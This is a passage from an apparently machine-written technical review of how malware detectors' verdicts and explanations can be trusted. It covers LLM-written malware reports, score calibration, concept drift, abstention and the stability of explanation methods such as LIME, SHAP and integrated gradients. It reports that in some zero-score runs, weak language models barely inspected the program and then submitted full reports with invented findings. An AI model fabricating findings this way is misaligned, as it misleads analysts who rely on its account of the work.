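The explanations of these false alarms were also specific and quoted real log entries. In one harmless scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence". Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms shared by at least four of the five models, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. An analyst who only checked that the named task existed would have confirmed a wrong conclusion. It would have been more useful to open the file that the task ran.

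A malware author could exploit the same habit by choosing dull names, though AuditBench includes no attempts to deceive the models. Analysts can catch some errors by checking one model's account against a different model's, because the models seldom made the same mistake, and 350 of the false alarms came from only one or two models. If the second model does not support the first one's account, the analyst has a reason to look at the evidence before acting. This check would not have caught the 19 shared errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are older than the strongest current models, so the error rates may have fallen, but a score that covers only correct answers would be just as incomplete for a newer model.

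### Tying each claim to evidence

*Malaika* aims to prevent such overstatements by controlling how the model examines an Android app. A program first lists functions that call sensitive parts of Android or contain suspicious text. An "Explorer" agent starts from one of these functions, requests summaries of the surrounding code and suggests what the code does. A "Reviewer" agent checks whether the code supports this claim and sends it back if it doesn't. The final report includes only accepted findings.

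Following evidence through an app can be hard. In one sample, a component intercepts incoming text messages and queues their contents, and a background task later sends them to a server. The component doesn't call the task directly, so a tool that only follows calls stops at the queue and misses the theft. The Explorer can read the code on both sides of the queue and connect the interception to the sending.

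The developers tested several systems on 20 apps. Each system had to name the attacker's techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, and the developers compared its answers with the techniques documented for the app's malware family. The counts below are totals for the 20 apps, while precision and recall were calculated for each app and then averaged. Precision is the share of reported techniques that were correct, and recall is the share of documented techniques that the system found.

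| System and language model | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75 | 37 | 68% | 25% | $0.33 |
| Malaika with GPT-5.4 | 64 | 57 | 42% | 23% | $1.67 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 159 | 110 | 59% | 51% | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V3.2 and added malware instructions | 41 | 209 | 16% | 13% | $0.42 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 56 | 41 | 56% | 19% | $0.96 |

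With the same DeepSeek model, Malaika's procedure produced far fewer false claims than a general coding agent. However, the procedure did not make up for using a weaker model. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 found roughly eight techniques per app, compared with Malaika's four, but it also reported five or six false ones, compared with two. A responder who must not miss a way back into the network may accept the extra checking, while someone who passes reports on to a client may prefer Malaika. Malaika also performed worse with GPT-5.4 than with DeepSeek, so a buyer cannot assume that it will be as precise with another model.

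The tools that locate relevant code contributed much more to Malaika's precision than the Reviewer, a second agent that assesses the evidence. Removing the tools raised false claims from 37 to 121, while removing the Reviewer raised them only to 40 and cut the cost by about half.

### Does background text help?

Many systems add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the case and adds them to the model's instructions. Ng and Milani Fard report that retrieval often made malware explanations worse. They gave the models VirusTotal reports, either alone or with passages from 26 documents about attack techniques, malware families and related topics. They scored each explanation's quality by its similarity to the one GPT-5.1 wrote *without* retrieval.

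This choice undermines the result. GPT-5.1 without retrieval scores 1.0 by definition, so retrieval could not raise its score. For DeepSeek-R1, retrieval lowered the score by 0.003 to 0.004, much less than the 0.01 that the paper treats as the smallest meaningful difference. GPT-OSS, a smaller open model, lost 0.022 with one search method and gained 0.009 with another. The one clear drop, for GPT-OSS, shows that its text moved further from GPT-5.1's answer, which may or may not have been correct. The paper's explanation for the drop is still plausible, which is that a sandbox report already contains the important facts and loosely related passages can draw the model towards a generic account of malware.

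Retrieval clearly helped in *Malaika*, where the comparison used documented techniques. Without retrieval, false techniques rose from 37 to 97 and precision fell from 68% to 32%, though the general quality of the reports changed little. Retrieval probably helped here because of its timing. Malaika's Explorer consults the ATT&CK catalogue only after finding a behaviour in the code, and uses the catalogue to name that behaviour. Retrieval therefore seems useful for giving an observed behaviour its standard name but risky as a source of facts about the file.

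### Language-model agents and human reverse engineers

The strongest results for a fresh analysis come from *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, October 2026), which gave nine language models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The models used the same professional disassembly software as the people and could not run the programs. Each report could earn up to seven points for understanding the program, such as recognising how the program encrypts data. The human figures below are for the ten people who earned the most points per unit of time on each program.

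| | First program, points out of 7 | Second program, points out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The three best models scored within one point of the top humans and took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 and 47 minutes. Newer models have replaced these models, so current systems can do at least this well on such programs.

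Anyone who buys a report without knowing which model wrote it risks getting a fabricated one from one of the weakest models. In 12 of the 17 runs that earned no points, the model made at most two real attempts to inspect the program, then submitted a complete write-up with invented findings. A reader could not have recognised these reports by their form, but could have spotted them immediately from a log of which functions the model opened. A tool can attach such a log to every report with almost no overhead.

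Doria and colleagues also found that the form of the code affects how well a language model performs. The open models gained 2.7 points on the first program when given the whole program as decompiled code, which resembles ordinary source code, but gained no clear benefit when given it as disassembled instructions. The semantic gap thus affects language models as well as people when they work from raw code.

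Both programs were small puzzles designed for a competition, not malware. Real malware is often packed or deliberately confusing, and many programs are too large to read at once. Doria and colleagues estimated that between 2% and 39% of real programs, depending on the type, would be too large even for a model that can hold a million tokens (short pieces of text). However, they also cite BINREX, an automated analysis agent that its developers have already tried on malware in an industrial setting.

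### Does a good report replace an explanation of the detector?

A reverse engineer wants to know what the file does, and a report that cites functions, addresses and conditions shows this more directly than any attribution. A ranking of functions is still somewhat useful as a quick guide to a program too large to read in full. An incident responder also learns more from the report than from an attribution, but still has to use logs to find out how the malware arrived and where else it ran.

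It is less clear whether full reports are worthwhile for triage, partly because of their cost. The detector described at the start of this report raises about 10,100 alerts per million files, nearly all of them false. Full reports on all these alerts would cost about $3,300 with Malaika, at $0.33 each, or about $15,500 with Claude Code, at $1.54 each. An attribution for a simple model costs almost nothing. Some organisations also cannot send confidential files to an outside model and have to run a possibly weaker one themselves. Organisations could reserve full reports for alerts that a quick first look does not resolve.

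A report is also weaker support for closing an alert than for escalating it. If the model finds the instruction that texts a premium number, the analyst can check it, but if the model finds nothing, the analyst has to rely on the search having been thorough. The detector's reasons can help by giving the analyst a specific question to put to the model. For the invented app, it is more useful to ask "What triggers the text messages, and where do the numbers come from?" than "Is this malicious?" The model should answer from the code before it is given the verdict, because a model told that the file was flagged may interpret ordinary features as signs of malware.

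The detector's maintainer needs an explanation of how the detector reached its score. Suppose a report correctly shows that a flagged app sends texts only when its user presses a button. The analyst closes the alert, but the detector has not changed. To correct it, the maintainer has to know that the texting permission and the advertising library produced the score. Otherwise the next version of this harmless app will raise the same alert, and someone will have to write another report.

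## How sure can an analyst be of the verdict and of the explanation?

The score in an alert may overstate the chance that the file is malware, and the accompanying explanation may change when the software recomputes it. A triager who sees "malicious (0.75)" above five ranked features cannot detect either problem from the display.

### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

A detector's scores are *calibrated* if each score matches the share of files with that score that are malicious. For example, about 90% of files that score about 0.9 should be malware. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out that modern neural networks are often badly miscalibrated and frequently give high confidence to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

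Developers can correct, or calibrate, the scores after training. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to do so with one of two standard methods. Platt scaling passes every score through a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Both methods learn the correction from files with known labels and keep the files in the same order by score, apart from ties. Calibration therefore changes what a score means but does not make the detector better at separating malware from harmless software.

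Even a calibrated score is accurate only for a particular mix of malicious and harmless files, because the chance that a flagged file is malicious depends on how common malware is. If 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files raises 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

The same arithmetic applies to scores. If a detector's score p is calibrated on data that is half malware, and the real mix has n harmless files for every malicious one, then

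odds of malware = p / (1 − p) × 1 / n.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a file is malicious on the balanced data. With 999 harmless files for every malicious one, the odds are 9 to 999, a chance of about 0.9%.

| Score on balanced data | Chance of malware at 1 malicious to 55 harmless | Chance at 1 malicious to 999 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 64% | 9% |
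| 0.999 | 95% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that only the mix of malicious and harmless files has changed, and that each kind still looks the way it did in the calibration data. The ratio of 1 to 55 comes from Alharbi and Syed, whose main test set is half malware. They have published a plan to repeat their measurements at more realistic ratios, including 1 to 55, but no results yet. Another research team considered that ratio close to what companies find on their own machines.

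The right ratio also depends on where the detector sits. Signature matching removes known malware first, so malware makes up a smaller share of the files that reach the next model. It makes up a much larger share of files that several tools have already marked as suspicious. The confidence figure that many practitioners ask for is therefore hard to use unless the vendor states what share of malware it assumes. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, a score calibrated on balanced data must reach about 0.9996 before the chance of malware is even 70%.

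### How changing malware erodes calibration

Researchers call the change in files over time *concept drift*. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, its main sources in malware are new functions, new ways of disguising code and adaptations to different environments. Harmless software changes too, as its developers add features.

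Both kinds of change affect calibration. Suppose that a maintainer finds 1,000 apps with scores near 0.9, of which 900 are malicious, so the score is accurate. A year later, banking apps have started to send texts to confirm payments, so another 600 harmless apps score near 0.9. Only 900 of the 1,600 apps, or 56%, are malicious, but the display still shows 0.9. A new malware family that uses none of the familiar features may score 0.05. The analyst then sees a confident benign verdict or, more likely, no alert.

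The decline can be fast. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android detector, trained on one year of data, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. To recalibrate, the maintainer needs recent files with reliable labels, which are the scarcest kind because someone has to analyse the files before labelling them.

Maintainers can also retrain on a schedule or when they detect drift. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, grouped similar malware samples into clusters, batch by batch, and retrained their models when the clusters became less distinct. Accuracy was generally within 1% of that of periodic retraining, with less computation. This helps the maintainer decide when to retrain, but a triager handling one alert still does not know whether that file is of a kind the detector has never seen.

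### Leaving the verdict open

A detector can withhold its verdict on a doubtful file and refer the file to an analyst. Researchers call this abstention, or classification with rejection. It requires a measure of doubt, and the detector's own score is the one that takes the least computation. Another is how far the scores of several separately trained networks differ. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) credits this method with better calibration but notes that it requires enormous computation on raw program files. The system it proposes instead measures instability in the reasoning of several AI agents.

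Transcendent, an older system for Android malware, compares each new file with labelled files that the maintainer has set aside. If the detector classifies a file as malicious, Transcendent measures how unusual the file is for malware and counts how many of the set-aside malicious files are at least as unusual. If only 4 out of 200 are, the file's credibility is 2%. Transcendent withholds the verdict when a file's credibility is below the cut-off.

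McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, trained a detector to call an app harmless, call it malware, or refer it. The detector gains points for correct verdicts and loses points for wrong ones, with malware counting about ten times as much as harmless apps. It loses a fixed number of points for every referral. If it refers an app that it would have classified correctly, it also loses ten times the points it would have gained. If it refers one that it would have got wrong, it gains a tenth of the points it would have lost. This scoring strongly discourages needless referrals.

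The tests compared DRMD with the best of three other models on four combinations of dataset and features. Without referrals or retraining, DRMD's F1 score over the test period was 5.2 points higher on average, but it was 3.7 points lower on one combination. Across the tests with referrals, the average gain was 14.5 points, but the gains varied widely (±12.9).

The most thorough test of abstention so far gives less encouraging results. Herzog and colleagues trained ten Android detectors, including DRMD, on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining them each month with the labels of 400 more apps. The detectors and their variants gave 16 ways of measuring doubt. For each measure, the researchers checked how many of a month's errors were among the 400 most doubtful apps, and how well the detector did on the rest after referring about 400 apps a month.

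| Detector | F1 on all apps | Share of errors among the 400 most doubtful | F1 on the apps it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 30.6% | 43.6% |
| DeepDrebin (a neural network on Drebin's features) | 38.5% | 30.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 26.7% | 45.4% |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 29.6% | 24.7% |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 29.7% | 23.1% |
| Drebin with Transcendent | 32.2% | 27.2% | 38.2% |

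Choosing apps at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors. Every measure of doubt caught more than that, but none caught a third. An analyst who reviewed every doubtful app would therefore still miss most of the detector's mistakes, because the detector gave those verdicts high confidence. Among the most confident 1% of DRMD's verdicts, 13% were wrong, which is higher than its overall error rate.

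Nine of the 16 measures also lowered the F1 score on the apps that the detector kept. Removing doubtful cases can lower the F1 score even as it lowers the error rate, as an invented example shows. Out of 1,000 apps, 100 are malicious. The detector finds 40 of them, misses 60 and raises 20 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 0.50. It then refers 100 apps: 25 correct detections, 10 false alarms, 5 missed malicious apps and 60 correctly cleared apps. The error rate on the rest falls from 8.0% to 7.2%, but the F1 score falls to 0.32 because the detector's confidence was lowest on the malware it had caught.

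An analyst will look at the 25 referred malicious apps, so they can still be caught. Herzog and colleagues say their measure covers only the apps the detector keeps, not the result after human review. A low figure is still a warning for organisations that let the detector's verdicts on those apps take effect automatically.

Transcendent's measure of doubt avoided this problem and raised the F1 score on kept apps by 6 to 7 points, but it did not stop the decline over time, and every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. The losses were partly specific to this dataset, since the five detectors tested on three older ones mostly had steady or rising scores. But a detector's measure of doubt can get worse even when its F1 score does not. In one test on an older dataset, DeepDrebin's F1 score rose while its measure of doubt became slightly worse than chance at ranking errors above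 correct verdicts.

Staffing also limits how often a detector can abstain. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that an average company can review 80 samples a day by hand and that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store. A company that received 10,000 apps a day could review fewer than 1% of them at that rate. The number of referrals is also hard to control. Herzog and colleagues reset each cut-off every month to match a target that averaged 11.7% of new apps, but the detectors referred between 8.9% and 23.6%.

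For triage, abstention is useful as a label on an alert. In Alharbi and Syed's design, a file that looks unlike the calibration data gets a flag but keeps its place in the queue. The analyst can then see both that the file scored 0.95 and that the score may be unreliable for files of this kind.

### Do the same reasons come back?

Uncertainty about the explanation needs a different measure. An explanation is stable if it stays the same over repeated runs or near-identical files. To put a number on this, researchers compare the top features of two explanations, A and B, using the Dice coefficient:

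similarity = 2 × (number of features in both) / (features in A + features in B).

Suppose a method explains the invented Android detector's verdict twice. The first run lists the texting permission, the phone-details permission and the advertising library. The second lists the two permissions and the server address. Two features appear in both lists, so the similarity is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. The library contributes 0.6 and the address 0.5, so a small error in estimating either could have swapped them. But to the analyst, the detector seems to have based the same verdict on different features.

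Many post-hoc methods make such errors because they rely on random samples. LIME, for example, alters the file's features at random, so another run produces slightly different weights. Drebin's weights involve no sampling, so repeated explanations of the same model are identical.

Fan and colleagues measured stability with the Android detectors and five explanation methods described earlier. They trained four nearly identical random forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, and compared the explanations of the same app across the four.

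LIME and SHAP scored around 0.85, so successive lists shared more than four in five features. Anchor, LORE and LEMNA scored below 0.6, and LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. (The 2024 paper *Position* puts all three below 0.5, but the original text gives 0.6 as the limit.) Fewer than three of LEMNA's top ten features were the same from one forest to the next.

LORE explains verdicts with rules, and its four rules for one app had an average similarity of 0.19, which is worse than the averages. According to the rule for the forest with 99 trees, the app did not call the function for sending texts, but according to the rule for the forest with 100 trees, it did. One of these rules was therefore wrong about a fact that anyone could check in the app's code.

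This test mixes two causes of instability, the explanation method and the model, because a faithful explanation should change if the model has changed. The forests' own lists of important features were almost identical, though, and LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for all four forests. Most of the instability in the other three methods therefore probably came from the methods. Running each method several times on a single forest would have separated the two causes completely.

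Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A tool that listed the same three suspicious permissions for every app would get a perfect stability score of 1, whatever the detector had computed. A verdict can be wrong even when its explanation is stable. The invented detector's weights are exact and never vary, but it flags legitimate messaging apps.

### Why several global methods scored zero

*Evaluating Rule-Based Global XAI Malware Detection Methods* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2023) tested methods that summarise a whole detector as a set of if-then rules. The study used 3,590 Android apps, half of them malicious, and compared the rules from repeated runs.

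| Method | Model explained | Number of rules | Stability | Accuracy of the rules as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | Random forest | 55 | 96% | 92.5% |
| inTrees | Random forest | 12 | 0% | 88.2% |
| deepRED | Neural network | 3 | 0% | 89.0% |
| REM-D | Neural network | 2 | 0% | 86.4% |
| ECLAIRE | Neural network | 2 | 0% | 92.3% |

A score of zero means that no rule recurred. This test is much stricter than comparing top features, because two rules that mention the same permissions but differ in one condition count as different rules. It was especially hard for ECLAIRE to pass, since each of its two rules contained more than 100 features. The rules from the three methods for neural networks also used transformed features that do not correspond to anything in the app, so an analyst could not have used these rules even if they had been stable.

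The zeros therefore cannot be compared with the scores of LEMNA or LORE, but they matter to a maintainer. If every run produces new rules, the maintainer cannot compare this month's rules with last month's to see what has changed in the detector.

SIRUS, whose designers aimed for stability, did much better, but its rules matched the forest poorly. The published precision and recall imply that the forest wrongly flagged about 0.8% of harmless apps, while the SIRUS rules wrongly flagged about 15%. The rules therefore disagree with the model they are meant to explain on at least one harmless app in seven.

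The probabilities in the rules also need correcting for the proportion of files that are malware. One SIRUS rule gives an 87% chance of malware if an app looks up the phone's number at least twice or asks for the subscriber's identity. That figure applies to a dataset that is half malware. If one app in 1,000 were malicious, the chance would be about 0.7%.

### Sorting files into families

Unstable explanations do the most harm when analysts compare them between files. Reverse engineers group malware into families so they can reuse earlier notes, decryption tools and lists of addresses to block. Grouping files by the model's explanations is unreliable when those explanations are unstable, even if two files flagged for the same five features look related.

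This works only if explanations are similar within a family and different between families. Fan and colleagues checked this for 36 Android families, using a family classifier instead of a malware detector. The figures below are average similarities between lists of the top five features.

| Method | Apps assigned to the same family | Apps assigned to different families |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.23 |
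| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Anchor | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| LORE | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| LEMNA | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Two apps from the same family typically share about four of their five top features with LIME, but only about one with LORE. In one case, LORE's explanations of two apps from the FakeInst family had nothing in common, while one of those explanations had a similarity of 0.8 with that of an app from a different family, SMSreg. An analyst who relied on these explanations would have grouped the FakeInst app with the wrong family.

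An average can hide large differences between malware families. SHAP's gap between the two kinds of pairs was 0.88 for one family and only 0.10 for another, although SHAP was as stable as LIME when the researchers retrained the family classifier. A team should test the method on families it already knows before it groups files by their explanations.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same verdict. Fan and colleagues compared five methods' explanations of the same model's verdict on the same app, and the average similarity was below 0.3 on every dataset. Bhusal and colleagues also found large differences between methods in three security tasks, including malware detection.

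Two methods can list different features and both be correct, because one may look for features that are necessary for the verdict and the other for features that are sufficient. The conflict is more serious when LIME and SHAP disagree about whether a permission counts for or against a malicious verdict, as they did for one real app. Someone then has to change that feature and see what happens to the score.

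Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence. LIME and SHAP both test the detector on artificial combinations of features, so a shared flaw can make them agree.

*Position* connects the disagreement to the Rashomon effect, in which different models can fit the same data equally well. The paper also cites a user study in which practitioners knew that their methods disagreed and often resolved the conflict arbitrarily, for instance by relying on their favourite method. In a SOC, two analysts could then record different reasons for the same verdict in their tickets.

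### Remedies and their limits

Repeating an explanation is the simplest way to deal with random variation. A tool could run LIME ten times and report that the texting permission was among the top three features every time, but the advertising library only six times. This is quick with LIME or SHAP, which took less than three seconds per app in the slowest case that Fan and colleagues describe. On the same dataset, Anchor took 156 seconds, so ten runs would take 26 minutes. Repetition does not remove a systematic error, which will be the same in every run.

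*Position* suggests combining several methods, or dividing the possible inputs into regions and explaining the model separately in each, but it reports no tests of either idea on malware. Combining methods is difficult because their weights are on different scales. For the app that all five methods explained, LEMNA's largest weight was 0.26 and LIME's was 0.02. A simple average would mostly reproduce LEMNA's list, and LEMNA was the least stable of the five. Averaging ranks would avoid this, but it would hide the methods' disagreement from the analyst.

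A tool could also compare the explanation with other software's findings about the file. Alharbi and Syed plan to translate each file's top features into known attacker techniques where possible, and measure the overlap with techniques that a separate tool found in the same file. They will then test whether low overlap helps identify wrong verdicts. If it does, the explanation would give the triager information about the verdict that the score lacks. They caution that high overlap would only make an explanation plausible, since the reference techniques contain errors too.

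None of these remedies addresses deliberate interference. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) shows that an attacker can manipulate an explanation separately from the verdict, so neither a correct verdict nor a reassuring explanation guarantees that the other is correct.

Analysts should therefore use an explanation to decide what to inspect, as Alharbi and Syed do, and not treat it as independent evidence that the score is correct.

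## Which explanation method suits which goal?

No single method suits every reader, because the methods calculate different quantities and fail in different ways. A method that leads a reverse engineer to the right instructions may be too slow for a maintainer with 100,000 files. A company that buys its detector may also lack the access to the model that the method requires.

### How the methods calculate relevance

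Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use a neural network's internal parameters, so Warnecke and colleagues call them white-box methods. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA are black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and the scores it returns.

The gradient method measures how fast the output y changes as feature xᵢ changes slightly:

rᵢ = ∂y / ∂xᵢ.

In the invented Android detector, the gradient of the score with respect to each feature is the feature's weight. The advertising library has a gradient of +0.6 even for an app that doesn't contain it, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature.

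Bhusal and colleagues point out that gradients can also miss features that a network relies on heavily, because a feature's gradient may be small once the output has levelled off. Suppose a detector adds up two features, the texting permission and the call that sends texts, but caps the total at 1, so that f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). If an app has both features, the uncapped total is 2. A slight change in either feature leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0.

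Integrated gradients solves this problem by starting from a baseline x′, such as an app with no features, and moving in a straight line to the real app x. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In the capped example, each gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each feature gets ½. The two values add up to 1, the difference between the app's score and the baseline's. The invented detector has a prediction confidence of 0.18 for the baseline and 0.75 for the flagged app. Integrated gradients divides the difference of 0.57 into +0.26 for the texting permission, +0.15 for phone details, +0.13 for the advertising library, +0.11 for the server address and −0.09 for the icon. These values add up to 0.56 because of rounding.

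The choice of baseline affects what integrated gradients can find. A feature with the same value in the file and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0. With an all-zero baseline, the method therefore cannot show that a PDF looked malicious because it lacked fonts, although missing fonts were a strong sign of malware in the PDF dataset described earlier. A typical harmless file is a better baseline for a maintainer looking for such artifacts.

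LRP starts with the network's output and works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the features. A related method, DeepLift, also works backwards but distributes the difference between the output for the file and the output for a reference input.

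LIME makes altered copies of the file, x̃₁ to x̃ₗ, by setting randomly chosen features to zero. It asks the detector to score each copy and then looks for the weighted sum g that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σⱼ π(x̃ⱼ) × (f(x̃ⱼ) − g(x̃ⱼ))².

The factor π gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weights in g are the explanation. The version of SHAP that Warnecke and colleagues tested follows the same procedure with a different π, so the fitted weights approximate each feature's average contribution across combinations of the other features.

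LEMNA fits a mixture of weighted sums and penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring features. This suits instruction sequences, where neighbouring instructions work together, but it can also spread relevance over long stretches of code.

### Six criteria for comparing them

Warnecke and colleagues test fidelity with a measure they call descriptive accuracy. They set the k highest-ranked features to zero and record how much of the original score remains:

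DAₖ(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, xₖ = 0).

The faster the score falls, the better the explanation has identified what the detector used. The table compares the correct ranking for the invented app with a poor one that puts the server address first and the advertising library second.

| Features removed | Confidence with the correct ranking | Confidence with the poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
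| Top one | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Top two | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The area under a curve of these values is smaller for the correct ranking, so lower figures are better. The other five criteria are easiest to understand from Warnecke and colleagues' examples of failures.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Few features have high relevance | On one malicious Android app, LRP marked 14 features as relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048 |
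| Completeness | The method produces a usable explanation for every input | SHAP gave every feature of a harmless app a relevance of zero |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same top features | Some of LEMNA's top features for a PDF had very little relevance in a second run |
| Efficiency | The analyst's normal work is not delayed | LEMNA took about an hour on the largest app, which had some 530,000 features |
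| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the verdict | Known attacks affect all six methods |

"Completeness" has a second meaning in this field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to mean that the relevances add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's. Integrated gradients has this property by design, so doing well on a test that rewards it is little evidence that the method is better in other ways.

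The completeness problem that Warnecke and colleagues describe mostly affects benign verdicts. A black-box method fits a model to the detector's verdicts on altered copies of an input, so it needs some copies to receive the opposite verdict. Deleting features often makes a malicious app look harmless but seldom does the reverse. Warnecke and colleagues report that too few copies changed verdict for about a third of inputs on average, and for two-thirds in one Android system, where most apps were harmless. Among malicious inputs, this happened for at most about 5% in any of the four systems. A triager who opens a malware alert will therefore rarely get an empty explanation, but a maintainer investigating malware that the detector missed may well get one.

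The attack on LIME and SHAP exploits the same altered copies. They look so unlike real files that a dishonest vendor could detect them and score them with a second, well-behaved model. An outside auditor would then receive a reassuring explanation of a model that is never used on real files. Attacks on the white-box methods need the network's parameters. They are also harder to carry out on software than on images, because a permission is either present or absent and cannot be changed slightly.

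### The 2020 comparison

Warnecke and colleagues compared the methods on the four security systems described earlier. Drebin+, one of the two Android detectors, is a small neural network that uses Drebin's features. The table gives averages over the four systems, except in the Drebin+ column.

| Method | Area under accuracy curve, Drebin+ (lower is better) | Area under accuracy curve, average | Sparsity (higher is better) | Top features shared between runs | Seconds per input |
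|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 100% | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.431 | 0.886 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.454 | 0.873 | 100% | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.772 | 35% | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.702 | 0.612 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.757 | 28% | 4.8 |

The accuracy, sparsity and stability figures are the same in the 2020 conference paper and in Warnecke's 2024 thesis. Both versions contain two slips about speed. The text says that integrated gradients and LRP take less than 50 milliseconds, but integrated gradients averaged 0.3 seconds in the measurements. The summary lists 0.05 seconds for LRP, which is the sum of its four run times rather than their average of 0.013 seconds.

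Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for people without access to the network. The white-box methods had their largest advantage on DAMD, the Android detector that reads instructions, where integrated gradients and LRP had areas of about 0.50 and every other method had at least 0.86. But LIME did as well as integrated gradients on source code.

DAMD was difficult for the black-box methods to explain. LIME, for example, estimated weights for up to half a million instructions from only 500 altered copies, so chance must have influenced much of the ranking. Two of its runs shared just 4% of their top 50 features. Fan and colleagues found LIME and SHAP far more stable on random forests with 295 features, which suggests the instability depends heavily on the model and the settings.

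This comparison is now mainly a historical benchmark. The networks had four to six layers, and the Drebin apps were from 2010 to 2012. Setting features to zero also creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on, which can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

The recommendation also leaves out decision trees, because integrated gradients and LRP work on neural networks. The best Windows detector in *EXE-Bench* was a set of decision trees. TreeSHAP is the natural choice for those, because it calculates contributions from the trees' structure instead of fitting a surrogate to random copies. The poor results for SHAP in the table are for the sampling version and should not count against TreeSHAP, though TreeSHAP still has SHAP's difficulty with overlapping features.

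### What later comparisons change

Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, confirm much of the older result. They compared methods on five tasks, including detecting malicious PDFs and sorting Windows malware into families. On PDFs, two runs of LIME shared 12% of their top ten features, two runs of SHAP 17% and two runs of LEMNA 38%, while integrated gradients was perfectly stable. Explaining all the test PDFs took 11 seconds with integrated gradients, more than three minutes with LIME, nearly seven minutes with SHAP and 38 minutes with LEMNA. There were at least 2,000 test files, so even LEMNA needed about a second for each. With 135 features, that is hardly a problem for an analyst handling one alert, though it is for someone explaining a whole collection.

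Their results for sparsity are different. SHAP was sparser than integrated gradients on four of the five tasks, and LEMNA was the sparsest method on PDFs. In the 2020 comparison, SHAP and LEMNA were both much less sparse than integrated gradients on PDFs. A maintainer should therefore measure sparsity on their own detector instead of relying on either ranking.

The best method in their removal test was occlusion, which Warnecke and colleagues did not include. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the change in the score. For the invented detector, this gives exactly the right weights. It fails on the capped example, though, because whichever feature it removes, the other keeps the score at 1.

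Results are more mixed for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in traffic. In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) applied versions of the six criteria to integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLift. Overall, these did slightly better than SHAP and LIME had in their earlier study, but the results varied greatly between datasets. On one dataset, changing the two features that LRP ranked highest changed the verdict for at least 96% of the samples in every class. On another, it did so for 5% to 33%. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods in production yet.

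They also measured descriptive accuracy by retraining the network without the top features. On one dataset, removing LRP's top features left the accuracy unchanged or raised it. This does not prove that LRP was wrong, because the new network could have found the same information in other features. Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it tests whether a feature is replaceable, not whether the original network used it.

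The result of a feature-replacement test depends on the replacement procedure as well as the feature ranking, as *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out. The study replaces the top features with average values and checks whether features with higher relevance change the score more. When it compared standard LIME with a protocol-aware version, the correlation changed sign in five of 12 cases.

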